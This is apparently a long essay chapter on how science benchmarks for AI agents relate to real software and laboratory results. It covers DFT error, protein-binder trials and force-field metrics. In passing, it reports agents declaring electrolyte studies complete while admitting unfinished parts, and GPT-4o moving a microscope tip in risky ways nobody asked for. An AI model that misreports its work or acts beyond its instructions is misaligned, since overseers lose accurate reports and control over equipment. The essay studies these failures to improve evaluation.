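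Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol by cause. Of 90 failed attempts at single tasks, 18 failed because of errors in using the software, such as an input file the program could not read. All 18 occurred in tasks where the agent wrote inputs without running them. The same three models had no workflow failures of this kind, because a program that rejects its input prints an error message and the agent can try again. Software errors caused the other six models to fail 25 single-task attempts and three workflow runs. Precomputation therefore counts mistakes that a researcher would discover within seconds of starting the program, and gives the agent no chance to fix them.

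In one such task, agents had to write LAMMPS inputs to simulate two stacked atom-thin sheets, one of tungsten disulfide and one of tungsten diselenide. The model has six types of atom, and the line that describes the force between the sheets needs an element name for each type. The manual doesn't state this rule, and its example has two types and two names. Every agent in the main comparison copied the pattern and gave two names, and all 15 repeated attempts by the three models had the same error. The paper lists LAMMPS among the programs that agents could run during single tasks, so they may have been able to test the file but not thought to do so. They could not have tested inputs for VASP or the other DFT programs.

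Brief trial runs would remedy this with fairly little computing time. *MDAgent2* (2026), a system that writes LAMMPS code, checks each script by launching it and stopping it after a short time. A precomputed test could offer agents the same check, so they would get the error message without running the full simulation. For VASP, though, this would bring back the licence problem.

A short launch would not expose every error the rules catch. Zhang and colleagues list six tasks on which several agents wrote the same wrong input. Judging by the descriptions, two of these errors, the element names and a pair of misnamed files, would probably have stopped the program. With the other four, the calculation would probably have run to the end. For example, the two sheets above attract each other through van der Waals forces, which ordinary DFT treats poorly, and no agent switched on VASP's correction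 for them. VASP would have relaxed the structure anyway and returned a plausible result. The check on the input file found the omission without a run or a reference value. The input tasks therefore penalize errors that would stop the program too harshly, but they are rather good at finding errors that would produce no error message.

Results from a lighter simulator, PHREEQC, suggest how much running the software can matter. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang and Qomi, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, based on 21 simulated scenarios. Letting agents run PHREEQC raised the scores of strong and middling agents by 15 to 41.5 percentage points, although they also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. The comparison overstates what agents would lose with precomputation, because the agents that couldn't run PHREEQC had no saved output to use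 either.

### What saved outputs leave out

In other cases, precomputation makes the work easier than it would be in research. The saved outputs come from a successful run, so an agent analysing them never has to judge whether the run can be trusted.

In the full chromium nitride workflow, the agent runs Wannier90 after the DFT calculation and before calculating the exchange constants. Wannier90 rewrites the electrons' wavefunctions, which extend through the whole crystal, as functions concentrated around particular atoms. It also prints the spread of each function, a measure of how concentrated it is. In successful runs, the spreads were 25 to 28 square ångströms. In nine of the 15 failed runs, the agent used unsuitable settings, and either the spreads were 105 to 215 square ångströms or the procedure never converged. The resulting exchange constants were off by as much as 116%. In all nine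 runs, the agent's own output contained warning signs, but the agent continued to the next stage.

An agent that makes this mistake in a workflow could still pass the matching single task, because that task supplies results from a good Wannier90 run. A tester could partly address this by also saving some bad runs and asking the agent which outputs it would trust. That would test whether the agent can recognise a problem when prompted, but not whether it would look for one unprompted.

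The two formats also produce different kinds of failure. For the three models above, scientific mistakes caused 38 of the 50 failed workflow runs but only 42 of the 90 failed single tasks. The contrast is less clear for the other models, which hit the time limit in half of their failed workflow runs. Still, a developer who looked only at the single tasks might spend too much effort on file formats.

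*ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (Wu, Niu et al., 2026) provides some evidence for computing simulations in advance. It tested eight combinations of model and harness on studying three battery electrolytes from start to finish in GROMACS, with the force-field parameters supplied. All 24 simulations were valid, but none of the eight studies met every scientific requirement. Some agents left out required analyses or used a wrong definition, and some declared the study complete while admitting that parts were unfinished. If agents can now run the simulations reliably and fail afterwards, giving them saved outputs would preserve most of the task's difficulty.

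That conclusion would be premature, because the weaknesses in the best study came from decisions that connect simulation and analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex used sound analysis methods, but its data were too limited to support some of the results. Each agent could simulate up to 100 nanoseconds per electrolyte and had to decide when it had enough data. An agent given a saved trajectory can report that the data are insufficient, but it can't collect more. Kumar and colleagues also found, with earlier models and a wider range of problems, that most silent failures came from the simulation rather than the analysis.

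A test can be hard even when it supplies saved simulation outputs. Some claims in AutoMat come with the final outputs, and the agent only has to decide whether they support the claim. Success rates on these claims were 36% to 45%, compared with 79% to 100% on CompMat-Bench's analysis tasks. Huang, Cao and colleagues tested models from early 2026 on AutoMat, which accounts for some of the difference. But their agents also had to work out which analysis each claim called for, while CompMat-Bench's full prompts give the method.

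### Skipping the run because it is hard to grade

MDArena, a benchmark of biomolecular simulations that Mouroug Anand, Hsu and colleagues released in August 2026, also tests the stages before and after a simulation but not the simulation itself. Its tasks come from real research projects and focus on preparing molecular systems and analysing results. According to Zhang and colleagues, MDArena omits the simulation because molecular dynamics is partly random and gives no single correct result to grade against. That reason would apply no matter how little computing the simulation required.

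Computing results in advance works better for some quantities than for others. If the agent has to report an average density, a tester can estimate the random error and set a tolerance to match, as MDGYM does. But if a protein changes shape only once in several microseconds, one correct simulation may catch the change and another may miss it, and it is hard to tell from a short run that anything is missing. DFT rarely has this problem. Huang, Cao and colleagues note that the same input file in the same computing environment gives exactly the same result, so a saved DFT output is a more reliable reference than a saved trajectory.

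Wu and colleagues report that MDArena's agents often carried out individual operations successfully but failed the whole task because they left out essential steps or did too little checking. A test can therefore expose poor planning and verification without running any dynamics simulations. But a test without them can't show whether an agent would notice that a simulation had become stuck in one shape of the protein, or would run it for longer, and a biologist relying on the agent would need both.

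## The case that only measurements of nature are enough

Even a flawless simulation can be wrong about the world. In one case, two programs calculated nearly the same diffusion rate for water, and both rates were too low by a factor of four. People who take the strictest of the four positions therefore want a test to end in a physical measurement, such as making a designed protein in a laboratory and testing whether it binds to its target.

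### Two kinds of error

Density functional theory shows how a correct calculation can still give the wrong answer about a real material. The theory is exact in principle, and it works with the electron density, which is much easier to handle than the full wavefunction. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation term, so the user picks an approximate formula, called a functional. PBE is one of the most common. The functional fixes the equations, which programs such as VASP then solve numerically, each with its own shortcuts. The answer can be wrong because the program solved the equations imperfectly or because the functional describes the material poorly.

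Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids*, measured the numerical error. A group of 69 developers and expert users ran 15 programs, in 40 variants, on crystals of 71 elements. They used PBE throughout, so any disagreement had to come from how the programs solved the equations. For each crystal they calculated the energy E at volumes V up to 6% above and below the equilibrium volume V₀. They then compared programs a and b by the root-mean-square gap between the two curves:

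Δ = √[ ∫ (E_b(V) − E_a(V))² dV / 0.12V₀ ]

Averaged over the 71 crystals, most recent methods differed by about 1 millielectronvolt per atom. That corresponds to an average volume difference of 0.38%, which is about how much high-quality measurements of the same metal differ for copper, silver and gold. For silicon, published PBE values of the lattice constant (the width of the crystal's repeating cube) once spanned 0.05 ångströms, but the newer versions agreed to within 0.01 ångströms.

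An executed benchmark could let agents use either VASP or a free program, because the two should give nearly the same reference values, at least for the volume and stiffness of simple crystals. The agreement depends on careful settings. Default settings sometimes shifted a result by a few millielectronvolts per atom, and some older descriptions of the atoms' inner electrons gave noticeably worse agreement.

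Close agreement between programs is not evidence that the PBE functional is accurate for silicon, because programs that use it share its errors. The size of these errors depends on the property. PBE gives a lattice constant of about 5.47 ångströms for silicon, less than 1% above the measured 5.43. Its value for the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, is about 0.6 electronvolts, roughly half the measured 1.17.

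Suppose a tester asks for silicon's band gap and uses an expert's PBE result of 0.61 electronvolts as the reference value. With a 5% tolerance, anything from 0.58 to 0.64 passes. An agent that submits 0.61 gets full marks, although its answer is 48% below the measured value. An engineer who trusted it would expect a silicon solar cell to absorb infrared light at wavelengths up to about 2,000 nanometres, when the real limit is around 1,100. Another agent that chose a functional requiring more computation and submitted 1.15 would fail, although its answer is within 2% of the measured value.

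Whether the test is at fault depends on its instructions. If they specified PBE, the agent that submitted 0.61 followed them, and its score is a fair measure of how well it ran the program. Most people who use DFT know that PBE underestimates band gaps, and would correct for it or choose another functional. But a test that grades only against PBE values doesn't check whether an agent can recognize the underestimate.

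Grading the calculation against experiment instead would catch the wrong band gap, but errors can cancel and produce the right number. An agent that set up its silicon run carelessly could get the measured lattice constant of 5.43 ångströms by luck and outscore one whose correct PBE run gave 5.47. A tester has to compare the result with both a reference calculation and experiment to learn whether the agent can calculate and whether the result is true.

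### Real data without a laboratory

A fairly easy way to test agents against nature is to give them data that somebody has already measured. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *SciWorkBench* for biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, using data from published articles and experts' private projects. They received 647 candidate tasks and kept 98 after automated checks, independent expert review and trial runs with agents. Each task describes a research problem and leaves the method to the agent, which works offline in a container. A language model then marks the results against criteria written by experts.

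GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest mean score of the 13 combinations of model and harness, at 57.38 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 57.31, and the weakest combination scored 22.12. These are averages of partial credit, so the best agent did not necessarily solve 57% of the tasks. Agents tended to check whether their code ran and their files existed more than whether the result fitted the evidence, so they often continued with an analysis that had gone wrong at an early step.

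Zhang, Han and colleagues complain that most existing benchmarks, including executed ones, replace research with artificial or highly structured tasks. Their comparison table rates seven benchmarks on five features. One feature is whether a benchmark excludes "proxy puzzles", by which they mean problems in mathematics, programming or logic with a scientific story around them. Terminal-Bench-Science gets the lowest of three marks on this feature, SciAgentGym the middle one and CORE-Bench the highest. Only SciWorkBench gets the highest mark on all five features.

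The complaint has some merit. Proving an inequality in Lean, as one Terminal-Bench-Science task requires, doesn't test how an agent handles noisy measurements. But the lowest mark stands for "little or no coverage", which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark that only accepts tasks from real research and has agents classify Greenland lakes from satellite images. The table defines its columns but gives no scoring procedure, so its marks amount to the builders' opinion of their competitors. A reader cannot tell who did the rating, how many tasks they read, or how many puzzles would lower a benchmark's mark.

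The one SciWorkBench task that its builders published in detail doesn't clearly deserve full marks either. It asks why some ruthenium oxide catalysts, which help to split water in acid, last longer than others. The agent must choose among five explanations, such as the ruthenium dissolving. The task's data are a reorganised copy of the tables behind a published article, not raw instrument output. Twenty of the 100 points are for auditing the files, including five for confirming that 117 files match their checksums, which are digital fingerprints that reveal any change. Checking files is a good habit, but other benchmarks are marked down in the table for this kind of programming chore. The other tasks may be better, but outsiders can't check because the builders have released neither the full data nor the grading code.

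SciWorkBench has a more basic limitation for anyone who accepts only measurements of nature as a test. Its data are measurements, but its answer key is somebody's interpretation of them. If that interpretation is wrong, an agent that finds the correct one loses points, just as the agent with the better band gap did. The agent also can't run another experiment when two explanations fit the data equally well.

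### Agents at a microscope

An atomic force microscope moves a fine tip across a surface and records the surface's shape. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, built AILA to operate one. A planning agent passes each job to one of two helpers, one that controls the microscope and one that analyses the images. They ran each of 100 tasks three times and counted a task as a success only if all three trials succeeded.

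AILA succeeded on 65% of the tasks with GPT-4o as its model and 33% with GPT-3.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on earlier question-and-answer tests about materials, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on the microscope tasks. Mandal and colleagues conclude that a model can know a field without being able to do experiments in it.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from four models and one reversal in rank. It is also unclear how much the microscope contributed to the reversal. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 51.7% of trials, and in more than half of these it had sent the job to the wrong helper. GPT-4o's most common error was faulty code. A mocked microscope would probably have exposed many of these failures. Only 66 of the 100 tasks used the helper that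 controls the instrument.

The real instrument mattered more in other ways, because vibration and slow drift distort the images and the operator has to tune the feedback that keeps the tip at the right height. In one demonstration, AILA took 45 images over 15 rounds of tuning. The similarity between scans in opposite directions, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.39 and 0.77 at first and above 0.81 by the end.

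The agents also did things nobody had asked for, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". In one case GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, but it then moved the tip in potentially risky ways. A stray movement breaks nothing in a simulator, and a tester who grades only the final answer may never notice it.

Other agents did well on real equipment in the same year. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a system that planned, ran and analysed experiments on quantum-computing hardware, and calibrated it as well as expert researchers did. The tasks were quite different from AILA's, so the results are weak evidence about which system is better, but they suggest that AILA's failures were not inevitable for an agent working with physical equipment.

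### Proteins that bind or don't

Protein design suits the strict position well because binding can be tested without knowing the correct answer in advance. A designer proposes a new protein that should stick to a given target, a laboratory makes it, and an instrument detects whether it binds.

In November 2026 OpenAI published such a test in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported the results in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound, at least one to each target. In a second experiment, the models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments,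 and 128 of 182 versions bound. The higher rate is unsurprising because redesigning part of a working protein is easier than inventing one.

The 10.9% is a result for the whole pipeline, so it cannot separate GPT-6.2's contribution from that of the specialised models. It is also lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the two figures come from separate experiments. On MotifBench, which checks designs by computation, GPT-6.2, the model used for the small proteins, also scored slightly below RFdiffusion's 27.8%, while OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7%. These results therefore do not show that the computed test favours OpenAI's models.

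*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) provides better evidence on how software results compare with measurements of nature. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked from a long prompt that described how to run such a project. They installed and ran open-source design programs, chose where on each target to bind, and chose which designs to submit. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins, and 354 of 1,320 bound.

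After the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh scored the designs again with programs that predict how two proteins fit together. For VEGF-A, a growth factor, the median score was 0.72, and 54 of 90 designs bound. The three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but only 0 of 90, 3 of 90 and 1 of 30 designs bound to them. A benchmark that used only the software's score would have rated these campaigns as almost equally good.

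The software's scores could not have predicted that a whole campaign would fail, but they were still useful for choosing among designs for the same target. Claude's rankings closely followed similar scores, and its top-ranked designs bound 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all the designs in those rankings.

Laboratory experiments can also show that an answer works when no expert had thought of it. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 revised a DNA-copying procedure over several rounds of real experiments and introduced a new mechanism that made the procedure 79 times as efficient. A grader comparing its proposal with an expert's protocol might well have marked the new step as a mistake.

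### Desk tests and the bench

AI systems also advise people who do the physical work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice helps. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA, that together model the production of a virus.

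Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). A separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two results suggest that a large benefit on computer-based tasks can shrink or disappear in laboratory work.

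The trial is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

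Even the top of that range is below the more than threefold gain in the desk-based study. But the two studies used different people and tasks, and their different starting points explain part of the gap. Accuracy can triple from 5%, but a success rate that starts at 55% would pass 100% before it doubled.

The failures at the bench had mixed causes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Novices may also have been unable to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, which matters less when an expert writes the test. In the DNA task, though, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, and a desk test on the same problem could have caught those errors.

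A desk score is therefore a poor predictor of how much a novice will achieve in a laboratory, though it can still help identify bad advice. The trial is less informative about agents that analyse data or control robots, because they don't rely on a beginner to do the lab work by hand. It also used models from mid-2025. A year later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It would take another trial to find out whether laboratory results have improved as well.

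### Why measurements cannot settle everything

Another trial on the same scale would need about 150 people and eight weeks, while a benchmark team can test a new model on existing software within days. Automation helps with some experiments. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. But robots can't speed up a cell that takes a day to divide, and many experiments have no automated version.

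Measurements are also noisy. When both of Shanehsazzadeh's laboratories measured the same 1,235 designs, they agreed on 89% of them. Another target clumped together during the measurements, which wasted all 120 of its designs. In the campaigns where each model worked on many targets at once, 104 of Mythos Preview's 390 designs bound, compared with 88 of Opus 4.8's 390. If the models were equally good and the designs were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so making and measuring 780 proteins did not establish which model was better.

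Even well-known materials do not always have one trustworthy measured value. Lejaeghere and colleagues note that measurements of the stiffness of rare-earth metals vary by up to 35%. A tester who used one of these as the reference value would have to set a very wide tolerance or risk failing correct answers. Careful DFT calculations in different programs differed on stiffness by an average of 4% over the 71 elements. A computed value is therefore often better for detecting an agent's mistakes, even when it is further from the true value.

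Much research is also done within the software itself. By 2016, more than 15,000 papers a year used DFT programs. Someone developing a better functional needs an agent that solves the PBE equations correctly, even where PBE gives wrong results for the material, because otherwise they can't tell whether the new functional is an improvement. An agent that adjusted its answers to match experiment without saying so would be useless for this.

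Researchers can also check the software against nature separately and reuse the result in every benchmark. Suppose a method is known to be within 1% of experiment for some property of a class of materials. An agent that comes within 5% of the method's output is then within about 6% of the measured value, without a new experiment for each agent. This works for silicon's lattice constant but not for its band gap if the method is PBE, though the size of that error is known. In protein design, nearly the same software score went with 54 successes in 90 on one target and none on another, so researchers still have to make the proteins for a new target.

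## Do scores on simplified tests predict results in the real software?

The four positions differ first on whether scores from simplified tests or saved outputs predict performance in the real software. Anyone who relies on these scores needs that to be true, at least roughly. To find out, researchers have to score the same systems on both the proxy and the real software. The CompMat-Bench results suggested that proxy scores may predict which of two systems will do better without predicting how well either will do.

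Much of the evidence comes from predictive models, because researchers have run many of them on the same data.

### Why a small force error can ruin a simulation

A machine-learned force field learns to predict forces from DFT calculations. Its developers usually hold back some of those calculations and report the mean absolute error on them:

MAE = (1/3N) Σ |F̂ − F|

where F̂ is a predicted force component, F is the DFT value, and the sum covers three components for each of N atoms. The usual unit is millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å). This force error is a proxy, since nobody has to run a simulation to get it.

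In a simulation, the force field predicts the forces that move the atoms, then predicts the forces at their new positions. An error can push the atoms into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Testing on the held-back calculations doesn't detect this problem if they come from the same correct trajectories as the training data.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. Suppose a force field makes a disastrous prediction for one arrangement in 100,000. A test on 10,000 arrangements has a 90% chance of including none of these. A simulation of 500,000 steps would meet about five, and would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. (This treats the steps as independent, which they aren't, so the figures are rough.)

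Averaging over atoms also hides large errors. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tracks the largest error on any atom separately from the average, because one badly mispredicted atom can crash a simulation. In a box of 192 atoms, an error of 1,000 meV/Å on a single atom raises the average by only about 5 meV/Å.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. A wrong force changes the system's energy only as far as it points along the atoms' motion:

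dE/dt = Σ vᵢ · (F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ)

where vᵢ is the velocity of atom i. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, started a 474-atom battery interface from the same positions with the same kinetic energy, but moving in two different directions. After a quarter of a femtosecond, one run had an 11.6% larger maximum force error, yet the error had done 36.1% less work on the system.

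Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved that a model with no physical laws built in can have a tiny prediction error and still sample almost entirely the wrong arrangements of atoms. Their proof doesn't establish how often this happens with force fields that people train in practice.

### Force error against simulation

In *Forces are not Enough* (2022), Fu, Wu and colleagues compared nine machine-learned force fields on both kinds of test. For liquid water, they trained each one on the same data and ran five simulations of 64 molecules for up to 500 picoseconds. They counted a simulation as failed once the typical spacing between atoms moved far outside its normal range.

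| Force field | Force error (meV/Å) | Average time before failure (ps) | Error in diffusion coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 (no failures) | 0.18 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | – |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 1.90 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | – |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 (no failures) | 2.23 |

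(A dash means that no run lasted the 100 picoseconds needed for an estimate. The reference diffusion coefficient is 2.3, in the same unit as the salt-water values.)

Force error did not predict how long these models lasted before failing. The rank correlation between accuracy and time before failure is about −0.3, so the more accurate models tended, if anything, to fail sooner, though nine models are too few to establish a trend. GemNet-T had less than half of NequIP's force error but lasted a twentieth as long, and neither more training data nor a shorter time step made GemNet-T stable. A stable model can also be inaccurate. SphereNet never failed, but its error in the diffusion coefficient was nearly as large as the coefficient itself.

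The same nine models gave a different result on LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions. Seven of them ran long enough to give a diffusion coefficient, and for these the rank correlation between force error and diffusion error is about 0.88. Most atoms in a solid stay near fixed sites, so a simulation is less likely to reach arrangements unlike those in the training data. But force error was still a poor guide to the size of the diffusion error. SchNet's force error was 22 times GemNet-T's, while its diffusion error was only 1.6 times as large. Even GemNet-T, the most accurate model, had a diffusion coefficient that was off by 0.24 from a reference value of 1.35, or 18%.

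In newer force fields too, a low force error does not guarantee a stable simulation. Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, trained five types on a 149-atom cluster of cadmium selenide and tried to simulate it for a nanosecond. Allegro had the lowest force error, at 12 to 14 meV/Å, but remained unstable even after they added 95 DFT calculations to its training data. NequIP, with about twice the error, completed the simulation without added data, and MACE completed it after they added 34 calculations. SchNet had by far the largest force error and was also the worst in simulation, breaking down within 40 picoseconds. These results come from one cluster at one temperature, and the ranking could well differ for another material.

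Some tests take force fields much further from their training data. *MLIP Arena* (2025) tested whether general-purpose force fields could simulate combustion in a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen heated to 3,000 kelvin. Their performance on this test was uncorrelated with their accuracy on ordinary crystals. Many of the models that ranked highest on crystals also did badly on isolated pairs of atoms, possibly because a crystal has many interactions whose errors can cancel out, while a pair has only one.

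Force error can also exaggerate the difference between models. In *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026), some models were unstable, but models of differing accuracy mostly gave similar radial distribution functions, which describe how atoms are spaced. An engineer who needed only the spacing would gain little from using the most accurate model.

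### A cheap check that makes force error more useful

One reason for these mismatches is that some force fields don't conserve energy. Some models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and calculate the forces from the energy's slope, so the atoms gain no energy when they move around a loop and return to where they started. Other models predict the forces directly, which is faster, but the atoms can gain energy on every loop, and the energy drifts over a long simulation.

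Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, showed that ordinary test errors hardly register this fault. Their standard model, eSEN, had a force error of 43.96 meV/Å on a set of inorganic materials. A version that predicted forces directly had 43.62, and one that limited how many neighbours each atom could have was at 44.11. The standard version conserved energy in simulations and the other two did not. (With a neighbour limit, the energy jumps whenever one atom displaces another from the list.)

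Among the models that conserved energy, those with lower test error tended to predict thermal conductivity and vibrational entropy better. Fu, Wood and colleagues therefore suggest running the energy check first and then comparing the models that pass by their test error. This seems a good compromise, since the check needs only fairly short simulations. But the properties they studied depend on small vibrations around a stable structure, so the check may be less informative for liquids or reactions. In 2022, for example, GemNet-T conserved energy in the lithium solid but still broke down in water.

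### Finding stable crystals

Materials scientists use predictive models to search for possible crystals that nobody has made. To a first approximation, a crystal is stable if no combination of other materials with the same elements in the same overall proportions has a lower energy. The lowest-energy combinations form a boundary called the convex hull. A crystal above the hull tends to break down into the materials on it, and one on or below the known hull counts as a discovery.

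*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 models on 215,488 candidate crystals, of which 32,942 were stable according to DFT. The best model, EquiformerV2 + DeNS, had an average error of 0.036 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.124 for always guessing the average energy. But 23% of the crystals it labelled stable were not, which meant about 8,500 false discoveries. MACE had an average error of 0.057, and 42% of the crystals it labelled stable were not, or about 19,000.

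The average error is misleading here because a stability label depends on which side of the hull a prediction falls. Suppose the best model's errors followed a bell curve with an average size of 0.036 electronvolts. A crystal 0.02 electronvolts above the hull would then have about a one in three chance of being labeled stable, while one 0.2 above would have almost none. Unstable candidates outnumber stable ones by more than five to one, so even if only a modest share of them lie just above the hull, they produce many false discoveries. Riebesell and colleagues call the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull the "triangle of peril".

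A model can get worse at the task while its average error improves. CGCNN+P, a variant of the older model CGCNN trained on slightly distorted crystals, had an average error of 0.113, down from 0.138 for CGCNN. But its predictions also clustered more tightly around the hull, where small errors change the label, and the share of its discoveries that were false rose from 56% to 61%.

Even so, ranking the models by average error worked quite well. Across the 13 models, average error has a rank correlation of about 0.91 with the F1 score, which combines the share of discoveries that are real with the share of stable crystals found. The top seven models are in the same order on both measures. The rankings differ among weaker models with similar errors, between 0.110 and 0.138. Anyone choosing from the full list by average error would have picked the best model, but could not have told from that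 number how many of its discoveries were false.

False discoveries matter less when a laboratory can check only the top-ranked candidates. Of the 10,000 crystals that EquiformerV2 + DeNS rated most stable, about 97% were stable according to DFT, because most were predicted to be well below the hull. Larger training sets have also reduced the problem. A 2025 version of eSEN had an average error of 0.018, and only 7% of its discoveries were false.

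The F1 score is closer to what a materials scientist needs than average error is, but it doesn't predict accuracy on every other property. Fu, Wood and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.925 for that version of eSEN and 0.917 for a later version of EquiformerV2. Their errors on thermal conductivity are 0.170 and 1.771, a tenfold difference. This EquiformerV2 model predicts forces directly, which does little harm when it only has to find a crystal's resting structure.

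### Designing molecules to please a formula

Molecule design adds a further difficulty, because the algorithm under test tries to raise the score. One early score was QED, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness. It rates eight simple properties, such as a molecule's weight and its number of aromatic rings, by how closely they match those of known drugs. Each property gets a desirability d between 0 and 1, and the unweighted form of the score is their geometric mean:

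QED = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₈)^(1/8)

Another early score, penalised logP, starts from how much better a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. It then subtracts penalties for molecules that look hard to make and for large rings:

penalised logP = logP − (difficulty of synthesis) − (penalty for large rings)

Both formulas take a fraction of a second to compute, and both lost their value as tests once algorithms could optimise them. Each extra carbon in a chain raises logP by roughly half a unit, so an algorithm can keep raising its score by proposing longer, greasier molecules that no chemist would want as a drug. QED has an upper limit, and *Tartarus* (Nigam, Tom and colleagues, 2022) notes that numerous methods had reached it, so QED can't rank those methods against each other.

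Part of the problem was how testers used these scores. GuacaMol, a set of similar design tasks, also produced many near-perfect results, but large differences between methods reappeared when researchers limited how many molecules each method could try. Changing how a simplified test is run can therefore sometimes make it informative again without any simulation.

Nigam and colleagues replaced the formulas with physical simulation. In one task, each method being tested designs molecules for a solar cell. A program turns each proposed molecule into a three-dimensional structure, searches for its lowest-energy shape, and calculates the energies of the electrons that matter for absorbing light. From these it estimates how efficiently the cell would convert sunlight, then subtracts a penalty if the molecule looks hard to make. Each method can propose at most 5,000 molecules within 24 hours, and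 the testers run it five times.

The ranking of the seven methods varied with the task. SMILES-LSTM-HC, a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text, came last at designing one component of a solar cell and first at designing the other. The rank correlation between those two tasks across all seven methods is about −0.2. Some of the differences are within the noise, so the rankings may be more consistent than this suggests. But if the ranking on one solar-cell task doesn't predict the ranking on another that uses the same simulation, it's hard to see how QED could predict the rankings on both.

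Method rankings on other tasks agreed closely. In three of these tasks, the methods must produce molecules that fit into a protein, and a docking program estimates how tightly each molecule binds. The rank correlation between the first two proteins is about 0.96, and the third gives much the same order. Testing on one protein would have been enough here to rank the methods on the others.

Algorithms exploited the score even when it came from physical simulation. Some of the best-scoring molecules for light-emitting displays contained reactive groups that would probably make them unstable. Nigam and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rule, which did not directly reward stability. Simulated scores are also proxies for laboratory results, and the two can differ widely, as the protein-binder campaigns showed.

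### What happens when steps are chained

Simplified tests for agents often cover a single step of a longer job. If a job has five independent steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. At 95% per step it would complete the job 77% of the time, and it would need about 98% per step to reach 90%.

If the steps of a job were independent, multiplying their success rates would predict the success rate for the whole job. Averaging them can give a badly wrong prediction. An agent that always succeeds at four steps and always fails at the fifth averages 80% but never completes the job.

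Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. If p is the chance of getting a step right and r is the chance of noticing a failure, one retry raises the success rate for that step to

s = p + (1 − p) × r × p

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting a step right on each attempt (p = 0.9), notices half of its failures (r = 0.5), and retries once when it notices one. It then completes each step 94.5% of the time (s = 0.945) and all five steps 75% of the time. If it noticed every failure, it would complete all five steps 95% of the time. Silent errors are so damaging because the agent rarely notices them, which puts r close to zero.

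Steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their success rates can give the wrong estimate of how many jobs an agent completes. Suppose an agent runs five-step jobs, of which 80% are easy and it never fails a step in them, while in the other 20% it fails half the steps. Its average success rate per step is 90%, which would mean completing 59% of jobs if the steps were independent. It completes 81%, because its failures are concentrated in the hard jobs. Multiplying gives too high an estimate when a long job makes each step harder, for example because the agent loses track of its instructions. If the success rate per step falls from 90% to 80%, the agent completes only 33% of five-step jobs.

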